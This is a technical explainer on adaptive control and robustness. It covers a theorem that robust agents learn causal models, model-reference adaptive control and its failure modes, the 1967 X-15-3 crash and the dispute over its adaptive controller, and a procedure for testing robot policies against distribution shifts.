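A policy that adapts to many shifts seems to need some knowledge of how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. It therefore predicts what happens under an intervention, when something outside the system changes a variable.

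Correlations alone are not enough to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose a warning lamp is usually lit when a floor is wet. A moisture sensor may be switching the lamp on, or the lamp's switch may also start a sprinkler, and the records could look the same in both cases. If someone turns the lamp on by hand, the floor gets wet only if the switch also starts the sprinkler. To choose well after being told about this intervention, an agent has to act as if it knows which explanation is true.

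The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision, which affects its reward but not the environment, and the best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities. An intervention can set a variable to a value or transform its value by a fixed rule, and it can do so at random. The agent is told which intervention has taken place. For almost all such problems, the agent's best decisions under every intervention determine the causal model of everything that affects the reward. The exceptions are problems in which, by coincidence, a variable never affects the average reward.

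The earlier floor crossing shows how someone could recover one number of the model. There, the best choice changes from fast to slow when the probability of a wet floor reaches 20 per cent. An observer does not know how often the floor is naturally wet. The observer tells the agent that a hose will wet the floor with probability m, and raises m until the agent changes from fast to slow. If this happens at m = 1/9, the natural probability q satisfies

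1/9 + (8/9)q = 0.2,

so q = 0.1. The agent never stated this number, but its choices depend on it. The full proof uses many such changes of decision to recover the other probabilities and the direction of each influence.

Richens and Everitt extend the result to agents that are slightly worse than optimal. If the agent switches to slow crossing only at m = 0.15, it loses at most about 1 point on average, and the same calculation gives q = 0.06. For small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret allowed, and weak causal links may be missing from the model. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

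The result requires low regret, which is stricter than acceptable performance. A robot that always crosses slowly earns 4 on every floor, and its regret never exceeds 6, but nobody could recover how often floors are wet from its behaviour. The same applies to the fixed controllers in earlier sections. "Learned a causal model" means only that the policy's decisions contain the same information as the model. A table of the right decision for every intervention would qualify, so the theorem does not show that a network stores the model in a recognisable form.

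The interventions also include changes to every variable in the environment, even those the agent cannot see. RMA's training, by contrast, varied a limited list of physical quantities within set ranges. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer kinds of shift to reveal some causal knowledge, but not the full model.

The theorem also excludes most of the problems discussed here, because a robot's action changes its next state and so affects later rewards. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such problems, since they excluded them mainly to simplify the proofs. A later paper, cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, claims in its title that the result holds "even under mediation", meaning in problems of this kind. Richens and others returned to the subject in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

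If the training data is not enough to determine whether the lamp responds to water or starts the sprinkler, no training method can guarantee good decisions after someone turns the lamp on by hand. A designer could find out by turning the lamp on a few times and checking whether the floor gets wet.

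## Controllers that adjust their own parameters while running

The policies in the previous section adapted by updating a summary of recent experience while their weights stayed fixed. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters as it runs, and it usually needs no prior training in simulation. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to autopilots of the 1950s. High-performance aircraft flew in a wide range of conditions, and a controller with constant gains suited only a small part of that range. An early rule from MIT moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared tracking error, but it could make the loop unstable if the adjustment lagged behind the error. (The X-15-3, a research aircraft with an adaptive controller, crashed in 1967.) Theorists therefore looked for rules with a proof of stability.

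### Following a reference model

Consider a plant with one variable,

x′ = ax + u,

where x′ is the rate of change of x, u is the control action and a is an unknown constant. The designer wants x to behave like the state of a reference model,

x_m′ = −m x_m + r,

where r is the command and m > 0 is the decay rate. The controller applies u = −kx + r. If k equalled k* = a + m, the plant would behave exactly like the model, but the designer doesn't know a and so can't calculate k*.

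Let e = x − x_m be the tracking error. Subtracting the model from the plant gives

e′ = −me − (k − k*)x.

Model-reference adaptive control updates the gain k by the rule k′ = g e x, where g > 0 sets how fast k adapts. For example, if x is positive and above the model's value, k rises and the controller pushes x down harder.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like stored energy that is never negative and never rises:

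V = ½e² + (k − k*)²/(2g).

Its rate of change is

V′ = e e′ + (k − k*)k′/g = −me² − (k − k*)ex + (k − k*)ex = −me².

The update rule makes the last two terms cancel, even though the controller never uses k*. V therefore cannot increase, so e and k stay bounded. Because V is also never negative, the integral of me² over all time is at most the starting value of V. If r is bounded, the rate of change of e is bounded too, so e must converge to zero.

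The proof gives only a loose bound on how large the error can become before it dies out. Since V never exceeds its starting value, e² never exceeds e(0)² + (k(0) − k*)²/g, where e(0) and k(0) are the starting error and gain. Suppose a = 1, m = 2, and k starts at 0, so the plant is unstable until k exceeds 1. With r = 0 and x_m = 0, we can solve the equations exactly.

| Starting error | Adaptation rate g | Largest error | Final k |
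| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.14 | 2.41 |

In the first row, the error grows tenfold because a small error changes k slowly. The proof guarantees only that the error stays below about 3. A larger g makes k adapt faster, which largely prevents this growth and also lowers the proven limit, so the proof gives no reason to restrict g.

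The proof also assumes that *a* is constant. After a sudden jump in *a*, *V* starts from a new value and the error shrinks to zero again. If *a* keeps drifting, *V* can rise and the error may never reach zero.

### Good tracking with the wrong gain

The correct gain in this example is k* = 3, but none of the four runs ends there. Once x reaches zero, the update g e x is also zero, so k stays at the value it has at that point.

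A constant command of r = 1 would change this. The model then settles at 0.5, and the plant can stay there only if k = 3. Any other gain produces an error, which keeps k moving. For one unknown parameter, the general condition is that there are positive numbers T and α for which

∫ x² dτ ≥ α over every time window of length T.

This condition is called persistent excitation, which means that the input varies enough to identify the unknown parameters from the data. With several parameters, a similar condition must hold for every weighted combination of the signals that multiply them. Suppose an unknown constant push c also acts on the plant, and the controller subtracts an adjustable offset l to cancel it. While x stays at 0.5, raising k by 2 and lowering l by 1 leaves the action unchanged, so the effects of k and l cannot be separated using the data. They can be separated if the command alternates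 between two levels.

Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that tracking does not require correct parameters, so a controller can perform well before it has learned them. But a gain that gives good tracking under the current command is only weak evidence of the plant's true parameters.

### Estimating first, then redesigning

The rule above adjusts the controller's gain directly. A self-tuning regulator instead estimates the plant's parameters, designs a controller as if the estimates were exact, and repeats both steps as data arrive. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) says that Kalman probably introduced this indirect approach in 1958, and that full stability proofs for self-tuning regulators and discrete-time model-reference controllers came only at the end of the 1970s.

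A controller that estimates its plant's parameters can handle a range of plants too wide for any fixed gain. In the loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + bu(t) from the discussion of robust control, it can compute b from one noise-free step with a non-zero action, whatever the size or sign of b. With noise, the controller usually fits the parameters by recursive least squares, which updates the best fit to all past data without storing the data.

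Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a method for handling sudden changes that uses several models of the plant. The controller switches to the model with the smallest recent prediction error and then fine-tunes its parameters.

A self-tuning regulator can also settle on wrong estimates that its own data never contradict. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + noise, with true values a = 1.2 and b = 1, and the designer wants to minimise the average of x² + u². The best gain k in the control law u = −kx is 0.79. If the regulator estimates a = 0.893 and b = 0.5, it uses a gain of 0.614, which is the best for that model. The model predicts that each step will multiply the state by 0.893 − 0.5 × 0.614 = 0.586, apart from noise. The real loop multiplies it by 1.2 − 0.614, which is also 0.586. More data from this loop will therefore keep supporting the wrong estimates, although the average of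 x² + u² is 7 per cent higher than with the best gain.

In Feldbaum's dual control, from the early 1960s, each action must both control the plant cautiously while its parameters are uncertain and probe the plant to reduce that uncertainty. Finding the best balance exactly requires solving a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which is usually impractical.

A simple form of probing adds a small random signal to each action. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 1 and the probing signal has a standard deviation of s, then after n steps the standard error in b is about 1/(s√n), and probing has added about 3.1ns² to the total cost. Reducing the standard error to 0.1, which is enough to tell b = 1 from b = 0.5, therefore adds about 310 to the total cost, whether the controller probes strongly for a few steps or weakly for many. The better gain lowers the cost by about 0.14 per step, so it takes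 roughly 2,000 steps to make up for the probing. If the plant changes more often than that, the regulator does better to keep its wrong model and not probe.

An alternative is to bias the estimates towards models that predict a low cost. Annaswamy and Fradkov attribute this approach to Campi and Kumar. It helps here because the true model predicts an average cost of 1.95, which is lower than the 2.10 that the wrong model predicts and the regulator actually gets.

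Probing may also push the machine past its limits. *Adaptive robust predictive control with sample-based persistent excitation* (2022) gives a method for a controller that plans several steps ahead. At each step, the controller checks whether its planned inputs will be persistently exciting and uses a fallback law if they won't be. The method keeps states and inputs within their limits throughout.

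### How the stability proofs failed in practice

The proofs of the late 1970s assumed that the designer knew the right form of equation and lacked only its parameter values. Real machines also have fast dynamics that designers leave out of the equation, such as the short time a motor takes to respond. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) examined how a wide class of adaptive algorithms behaves when such dynamics are present and a disturbance affects the output.

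Their best-known example has the plant x′ = −x + 2v, where v is the output of an actuator. The designer assumes that v equals the command u. The actuator actually obeys

v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u,

so it follows slow commands with a delay of about 0.13 seconds. The reference model has a decay rate of 3, and the correct feedback gain is k = 1. If the designer's assumption were true, every larger gain would also be stable. With the real actuator, the loop becomes unstable when k exceeds about 17. A fixed controller with k = 1 is nowhere near this limit.

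Suppose the sensor in the adaptive version always reads 1 unit too high, the command is zero, and g = 1. The controller receives y = x + 1 and updates its gain by k′ = y², so the gain never falls. The loop settles quickly compared with the gain, so y is close to 1/(1 + 2k).

| Time | Feedback gain k | Error the controller sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 1 minute | 3.1 | 0.14 |
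| 10 minutes | 7.2 | 0.07 |
| 1 hour | 13.4 | 0.04 |
| 2 hours | 17.05 | Unstable |

The measured error falls steadily for two hours, so an operator would think the controller was improving. The loop then becomes unstable without any further change in the plant or the sensor.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) traces the problem to a step that all the algorithms share, in which they multiply the error by another signal and integrate the product to get a gain. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product usually has a non-zero average, so the gain drifts over time. For an error A sin(ωt + φ) and a signal B + C sin ωt, the average drift is ½AC cos φ per unit of time. The control law then multiplies the drifting gain by the signal again, which can produce a growing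 oscillation.

A disturbance of any frequency can put the same sine wave into both signals. So can the command, if it contains a frequency at which the plant doesn't match the model. In the example, the most dangerous frequency is about 2.6 cycles per second, at which the plant and actuator together delay a signal by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error.

This complicates the advice to use a persistently exciting command, because a fast command can excite dynamics that the model omits. Rohrs and colleagues later specified that the excitation must be mainly at low frequencies, and warned that even then the loop might tolerate only extremely small modelling errors and disturbances.

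The 1983 report concluded that physical systems running these algorithms would "eventually become unstable". In the 1985 journal version, which had the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues limited the conclusion to the algorithms as published and asked how the adaptive systems then in use differed from them.

A drifting gain can also cause temporary failures, called bursting. In a discrete-time loop that multiplies its state by a − bk at each step, the gain k may drift unnoticed until this factor is close to −1. The state then starts to oscillate. The oscillations provide the information that the controller lacked while the state was quiet, so it corrects k and the oscillations die out, after which the drift can begin again. Annaswamy and Fradkov list persistent excitation as a safeguard against bursting, provided it is strong enough compared with the disturbances.

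### Repairs and their costs

*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) compares the standard repairs with familiar techniques for training neural networks. The table applies each repair to the sensor error in the previous example.

| Repair | Change to the update | What happens to k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead zone | No update while the error is below 0.1 | Stops at 4.5 |
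| Leakage | Subtract 0.01k | Settles near 2.6 |
| Projection | Keep k at or below 10 | Stops at 10 |
| Normalisation | Divide by 1 + y² | Passes 17 after about 2 hours |

A dead zone resembles early stopping, in which training ends before the network fits noise. The controller no longer adapts to remove errors smaller than the threshold. The designer also needs to know how large the disturbance can be. In the example, a threshold of 0.02 would be too small, because k would pass 17 before the error fell that low.

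Leakage is equivalent to the common practice of penalising large weights. It steadily pulls the gain towards zero, even when the gain is right. In the unstable plant x′ = x + u, the gain falls until it is too weak to hold x at zero. With the same leakage rate of 0.01, x settles at 0.1 or −0.1, although nothing disturbs the plant. Without leakage, the error would shrink to zero. One variant makes the leakage proportional to the size of the error, so that it fades as tracking improves.

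Projection keeps the parameters inside a region chosen in advance, as projected gradient descent does. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that projection keeps every signal bounded in a one-variable plant, for any bounded command and for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. In the proof, a large error quickly drives the gain to its upper limit. At that limit, the loop behaves like a stable loop with a fixed gain, so the error cannot grow without bound.

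Their plant is x′ = ax + v. Suppose a lies between −1 and 1, the model's decay rate is 3, and the actuator is the one above. The upper limit on k must then be above 4 to include every correct gain, and below about 26 to keep the loop stable. The theorem therefore covers only plants that a fixed gain at the upper limit would also stabilise. Adaptation may still improve tracking within that range, but the theorem guarantees only that errors stay bounded.

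Normalisation makes the update smaller when signals are large, much as optimisers such as Adam scale their steps. It prevents sudden, large changes in the gain but barely affects the slow drift in the example, where the signals are small. It also slows the response when the controller most needs to act. In the unstable plant with a = 1 and g = 1, starting from k = 0, an initial error of 10 peaks at 10.05 without normalisation and at about 16.5 with it.

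### A limit on every feedback law

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How Much Uncertainty Can Be Dealt with by Feedback?*, asked what any feedback law could achieve, even one with perfect memory and unlimited computing power. Their basic plant is

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where w is a bounded disturbance and f is an unknown function whose slope is never steeper than L. They proved that some feedback law keeps x bounded for every such f if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. If L is at or above this value, every feedback law fails for some f.

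A rough argument without disturbances shows where this number comes from. The controller knows f only at states it has visited. Suppose the newest state lies a distance d outside the range of earlier states, and let R be the width of the range including the new state. The value of f there is uncertain by Ld in either direction. The controller's best choice is to aim for the middle of the range, but f may still put the next state a distance Ld from the middle. That is Ld − R/2 beyond the edge, which becomes the next d. Combining two successive steps gives

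d(t+1) = (L + ½)d(t) − L d(t−1).

When L is below 3/2 + √2, the solutions of this equation oscillate, so d eventually falls to zero and the state lands among states the controller already has information about. With L = 2.5 and both d and R starting at 1, the range stops growing after seven steps, at 42 times its original width. With L = 3, the first five values of d are 1, 2.5, 5.75, 12.6 and 26.9, and d eventually about doubles at each step.

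Learning helps a great deal here, because f could be either Lx or −Lx, and no fixed gain can stabilise both if L is 1 or more. The limit also depends on how much the designer knows about f. If f is known to be a straight line through zero, but its slope is unknown, an adaptive controller can stabilise the plant however steep the line is. Knowing the form of the equation can therefore help more than a better learning algorithm.

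### Adaptive loops around learned policies

An adaptive controller can correct for some differences between a simulator and the real plant, but the methods above only follow a given reference. Reinforcement learning can choose a good reference, even for a complicated goal. Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021) combine the two in *Integration of adaptive control and reinforcement learning for real-time control and learning*. They train a policy in simulation and use the simulated system as the reference model. On the real plant, an adaptive inner loop adjusts the policy's commands so that the plant behaves like the simulation.

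If a motor loses half its strength, for example, the inner loop learns to double the commands. Under the paper's assumptions, the plant's state stays bounded from any starting point and converges to the reference state without further training of the policy. The paper assumes that the controller can measure the full state and that the policy keeps the simulated system bounded. It also assumes that the unknown effects are weighted sums of known functions and enter through the same channels as the control action, so that an action can cancel them.

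Making a damaged plant behave like the undamaged one may not be the best goal. An example is the plant x′ = x + λu with the cost ∫(x² + u²)dt and x starting at 1. The best policy for λ = 1 is u = −2.41x. The table shows this policy's cost after λ drops to 0.5.

| Policy when λ = 0.5 | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Original policy, unchanged | 16.5 |
| Commands doubled to match the undamaged plant | 8.6 |
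| Best policy for the damaged plant | 8.5 |

The inner loop recovers almost all the lost performance here, not counting the performance lost while it adapts. It would do worse if the motor were already near its maximum, because it could not double the command. Annaswamy and colleagues extend the method to limited actuators, but they guarantee bounded behaviour in that case only if the state and parameter estimates start within a certain region. They tested the method in simulation on a quadrotor landing on a moving platform.

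L1 adaptive control is another way to add adaptation to an existing controller. It estimates disturbances and model errors quickly but passes its correction through a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes that could excite dynamics the model omits. The overview *L1 adaptive control* uses Rohrs's example to illustrate the trade-off between performance and robustness, and includes several flight tests.

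The filter also leaves fast disturbances mostly uncorrected. Even with perfect estimates, a simple filter with a cutoff of 5 radians per second leaves 20 per cent of a disturbance at 1 radian per second and 97 per cent of one at 20. Raising the cutoff removes more of the disturbance but makes the controller less tolerant of delays and unmodelled dynamics.

Neural-Fly, which O'Connell, Shi and colleagues published in 2022, learns in advance which functions the adaptive controller should combine. It treats the forces on a drone in different winds as different mixtures of the same basic patterns. A neural network learned these patterns from 12 minutes of flight data, recorded in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. In flight, the network stays fixed, and an adaptive law with leakage updates only the mixture weights, using both the tracking error and the error in the predicted force.

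In a wind tunnel, the drone flew in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, about twice the fastest in training. Its tracking errors were substantially smaller than those of the nonlinear and adaptive controllers it was compared with. Adapting a few weights is much easier to analyse than retraining a network in flight, so the researchers could prove that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to a bounded level. That level depends partly on how well the learned patterns describe the new wind.

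More recent work tries to learn the correct parameters without constant probing. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) uses recorded data from the plant as well as the current tracking error. Its condition on the data requires the signals to have varied enough during some finite period, but not indefinitely. If a disturbance affected the recorded data, the controlled plant may continue to deviate from the reference model.

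A recorded measurement can replace continued excitation. For example, in the plant x′ = ax + u, measuring x, x′ and u once while x is not zero gives a = (x′ − u)/x, and the controller can keep using this value after x settles at zero. If an unseen disturbance of 0.1 acts on the plant during the measurement, when x is 1, the calculated value of a is wrong by 0.1. The recorded measurement also goes out of date if a changes.

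## The loss of the X-15-3 and the dispute over its adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. It reached 6.7 times the speed of sound and climbed above 350,000 feet. Two of the three X-15s used controllers with fixed gains, while the third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to that date in which a crew died on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Engineers disagree about how much the adaptation contributed to the accident.

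### A gain held at the edge of instability

An aircraft's control surfaces work by deflecting air, so the right gain depends on how dense the air is. Designers often adjust the gain according to measured airspeed and altitude, but the MH-96 did not use those measurements.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, and a reference model turned the command into a desired rate. The controller then moved the surfaces according to the difference between the desired and measured rates, multiplied by the gain. It set the gain as follows:

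1. Filter the control signal to keep only oscillations near the frequency at which the loop would first become unstable.
2. Compare the size of these oscillations with a fixed threshold.
3. Lower the gain if they are above the threshold, and raise it if they are below.

The earlier loop multiplies its error by 1.2 − bk at each step, so the error oscillates without dying out when bk reaches 2.2. This rule would therefore raise k until bk was close to 2.2. Whenever b halved, k would double, so the response would stay nearly the same without anyone measuring b. But the loop would have almost no gain margin. Thompson and Welsh confirm in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970) that the designers intended this, because they wanted the highest possible gain at all times.

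The rule worked well for the kind of change it was designed for. Engineers altered the X-15's aerodynamics on a ground simulator until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96.

Pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft similarly in most phases of flight but preferred the adaptive MH-96 in thin air. During re-entry with fixed gains, the aircraft was often still oscillating when it reached denser air. The frequency then changed so quickly that a pilot who tried to damp the motion by hand could make it worse. The MH-96's higher gain removed most of the oscillation earlier. The controller could also hold the aircraft's attitude automatically and let one stick operate both the control surfaces and the reaction controls, small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for the control surfaces to work. One pilot wrote that this left him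 time to check his instruments and go "sightseeing".

Some of these advantages had little to do with adaptation. Thompson and Welsh point out that a fixed-gain controller could also hold the aircraft's attitude, and that the other two X-15s handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6.

### Problems before the accident

The controller lowered the gain unnecessarily when turbulence, electrical noise or abrupt stick movements produced oscillation at the chosen frequency. It could also make the more dangerous error of continuing to raise the gain after the loop had become unstable, because a large, slow signal could drive the electronics to their limit and mask the real oscillation.

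The tail surfaces also could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. They moved together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to roll it. NASA describes two flights on which pitch control used everything the surfaces could deliver, and the pilot briefly lost roll control. One of these incidents began with a modest pitch command and some roll. The gain was far too high for the conditions, so even small commands could saturate the electronics.

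Another problem appeared late in development, when the less powerful fixed-gain system made the tail structure vibrate in flight. The MH-96 had higher gains, so it needed a deep notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies. The filter also delayed the signals it let through, and this lag caused sustained oscillations. The engineers compromised between blocking the vibration and limiting the lag, which required them to reduce the maximum and minimum gains.

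### The last flight

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a detailed timeline of the flight. A B-52 released the X-15-3 at 45,000 feet with all systems working normally.

| Time after release | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 min 0 s | A motor in a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1 min 33 s | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, during which the nose starts to drift to the right |
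| 2 min 21 s | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 2 min 44 s | Ground control tells Adams he is "over the top" of the climb |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams switches to a second stick that fires the reaction controls directly |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at their maximum speed |
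| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Thompson and Welsh used the recorded data to explain the controller's part in this. The electrical noise repeatedly drove the gains down. In dense air this would hardly have mattered, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the average gain to switch the main stick's link to the reaction controls on and off. The link came on at 90 per cent of maximum gain and went off at 60 per cent, so it was off for most of the flight above the atmosphere.

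No cockpit instrument showed Adams this. Whenever he was due to perform a manoeuvre, the reaction controls happened to have just come back on, so the aircraft responded. After the aircraft peaked at about 266,000 feet (81 km), he was using the second stick and apparently misread his attitude display. He turned the nose further from the direction of flight until, at 240,000 feet, the aircraft was flying sideways. It then entered a spin at nearly Mach 5.

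During the spin, Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation masked the signal that normally lowered the gains, and they all rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, through some combination of control inputs and its own stability, and fell quickly into denser air. The pitch gain should then have dropped, but it stayed too high and the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum speed. Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll, and the growing forces broke the aircraft apart at 60,000 to 65,000 feet.

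The speed limit mattered because the surface could follow small commands but not large ones at the same frequency. At 26 degrees per second, a surface takes 0.77 seconds to move through 20 degrees, so it can swing back and forth across that range about 0.65 times per second. At this frequency, a smooth swing of 2 degrees either way requires a top speed of only 8 degrees per second, which the surface can reach. A commanded swing of 20 degrees either way would require 82 degrees per second. The surface would move only 10 degrees either way and lag the command by an extra sixth of a cycle.

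A loop can therefore be stable for small movements and unstable for large ones. The lag from the speed limit also adds to the lag from the notch filter. Marino and Sodja (2026) say in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems* that the combined effect of limits on actuator speed and acceleration remains largely unexplored.

### The case for a modern adaptive controller

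In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked how a modern adaptive controller would have handled the accident. They simulated the aircraft using aerodynamic data from flights, wind tunnels and theory, and reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions. They wrote that recorded data from the crash were not available, so they took the order of events from an account based on radio conversations.

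Dydek and colleagues modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft's heading drifted to about 15 degrees off course and paused there, as in the account of the real flight. Near its peak altitude the simulated aircraft left the planned path, then dived and began to spin. They concluded that the failure had changed the aircraft's dynamics too much for the MH-96's adjustable gain to handle.

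The paper's replacement controller combines linear-quadratic controllers, computed for ten points along the planned flight, with a model-reference adaptive law. The adaptive law has a stability proof and allows for control surfaces that have reached their travel limits. With the same failure, this controller completed the manoeuvre almost as well as it did with an undamaged aircraft. The paper claims that with such a controller all 200 or so X-15 flights "would have been performed safely, without incident".

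This claim goes well beyond the evidence. The simulation shows that a large loss of effectiveness in one surface could produce a similar flight path and that the new controller can handle that loss, but not that the loss occurred. Thompson and Welsh, who published a time history of the flight in 1970, describe reduced gains and a disengagement of about five seconds, but no lasting damage to one surface. They attribute the final change of heading to Adams's inputs while the automatic reaction controls were off.

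The simulation also leaves out the reaction controls, although the X-15 depended on them near its peak altitude. Dydek and colleagues give a limit on how far the tail surfaces could move but not on how fast. With the paper's actuator values, a surface would follow the 20-degree command from the earlier calculation with a lag of less than one degree. The simulated gains oscillated, but the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, so it never reached the situation in which the real tail surfaces began to oscillate.

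The simulated comparison also cannot show how much the adaptive law contributed, because the new controller measured more of the aircraft's motion and had a better baseline design as well as a different adaptive law. In addition, the test used the kind of failure that the new law was built to correct.

The later journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious. It examines "how and what if" scenarios and discusses how the controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash. The article won an outstanding paper award from the IEEE Control Systems Society in 2011.

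### NASA's second look

NASA's 2014 review aimed to settle the remaining questions about the aircraft's failures, including those of the adaptive controller. A companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), combined reconstructed flight data with a simulation of the control system. It examined failures in the electrical power, instruments and controller, and how each affected Adams's decisions.

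Barshi and colleagues conclude that oscillations induced by the MH-96 adaptive controller destroyed the aircraft, but they list the controller among the accident's contributing factors, not its causal ones. They include it because it was known to oscillate near maximum gain and because a fault in it could interfere with the pilot's control. The two causal factors they name are that management had not required environmental testing of the experiment that caused the arcing, and that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to possible control problems and false data.

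Part of the dispute is about which event needs explaining. The arcing started the sequence that led to the spin, but the aircraft had already left the spin when the tail surfaces began to oscillate. A fixed controller with the same high gain, filters and actuators could have oscillated too. But the adaptive rule had raised the gain to its maximum during the spin and failed to lower it afterwards.

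Thompson and Welsh had taken a middle position in 1970. They thought faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final oscillation, but held that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved" because it was supposed to work despite such practical limitations.

NASA's reconstruction draws on the recorded data, so it is better evidence of what happened on the flight. The 2008 simulation is more useful for judging how well a newer controller handles one specified failure. To find out whether that controller would have saved the X-15-3, someone would have to test it with electrical noise, reaction controls that switch off without warning, and tail surfaces that can move only at a limited speed.

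Both accounts attribute the accident to behaviour that the controller's design did not allow for. Dydek and colleagues identify a sudden loss of effectiveness, while the NASA work points to interactions between the electrical system, the controller and the pilot. The gain rule worked as its designers had specified, much as the adaptive laws did in Rohrs's counterexample. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that an adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, uses concepts from the X-15.

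### The pilot and ground control

Adams had switched his main attitude display to its less common mode for his experiments, but when he took over with the second stick, he seems to have responded to it as if it were in its usual mode. He was also supposed to disengage the MH-96 at that point and evidently forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that doing so would probably have prevented the final oscillation. They also stress his extremely high workload and the lack of a reliable backup source of information when the flight computer malfunctioned.

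The original investigators suggested that Adams was prone to vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the planned manoeuvres.

People on the ground had several signs of trouble. Data from the aircraft became erratic one minute after release, and Adams reported warning lights and the loss of his dampers. Ground control still told him that his heading was "real good" about a minute before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when these signs appeared. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original investigators recommended a heading display for the control room.

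## Testing a policy against changes before release

The X-15-3's adaptive controller handled altered aerodynamics on a ground simulator, but not the combination of problems on the fatal flight. Tests before release should therefore cover combinations of changes as well as single changes.

### A test procedure

1. Freeze the policy, so that it gets no further training. Also fix its software, the rate at which it acts and the length of its observation history, because changing any of these alters the system under test, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.
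2. List the places where a change can enter.
3. Vary one condition at a time, from its normal value to well past the range in training.
4. Combine changes.
5. Change conditions during a run as well as between runs.
6. Search for the conditions in which the policy does worst.
7. Run the policy on the real machine.

For step 2, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, distinguish six places.

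| Where the change enters | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Dynamics | A limb is heavier or a motor weaker |
| Observation | A sensor is noisy or reads too high |
| Action | The motor receives a distorted command |
| Reward or cost | The feedback used for learning is noisy |
| Delay | A command takes effect one step late |
| Meaning of the scene | The goal has moved or the lighting is different |

A change in reward cannot alter the actions of a frozen policy unless the policy receives the reward as an input, as in RL².

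Chen and colleagues, for example, tested policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, using values more extreme than the ranges some of the policies had trained on. The table compares those ranges with the test values.

| Condition | Training | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of body parts | 70 to 130% of normal | 150% |
| Shift in centre of mass | Up to 10 cm | 15 cm |
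| Noise in motor torque | 10% of the limit | 20% |
| Delay before an action | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

If possible, the sweep should continue until the policy fails, because performance can collapse suddenly. In the one-variable loop from the discussion of robust control, the controller with k = 1.2 still works tolerably when b is 1.5 but is barely stable when b is 1.8. A tester who stopped at 1.5 would not know how close the limit was.

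Sweeping one condition at a time also misses failures like that of the simplified satellite, which tolerated an error in either input alone but not small errors in both. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since six conditions with five values each give 15,625 combinations. The tester therefore has to pick conditions that are likely to occur together, such as a heavy load and a hot, weak motor.

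Step 5 is necessary because a loop can be stable under each of two conditions but unstable when conditions switch between the two. The controller with memory in the robust control example is stable for any constant b between 0.1 and 9.9, but if b alternates between 1 and 6 at every step, the error roughly doubles every two steps.

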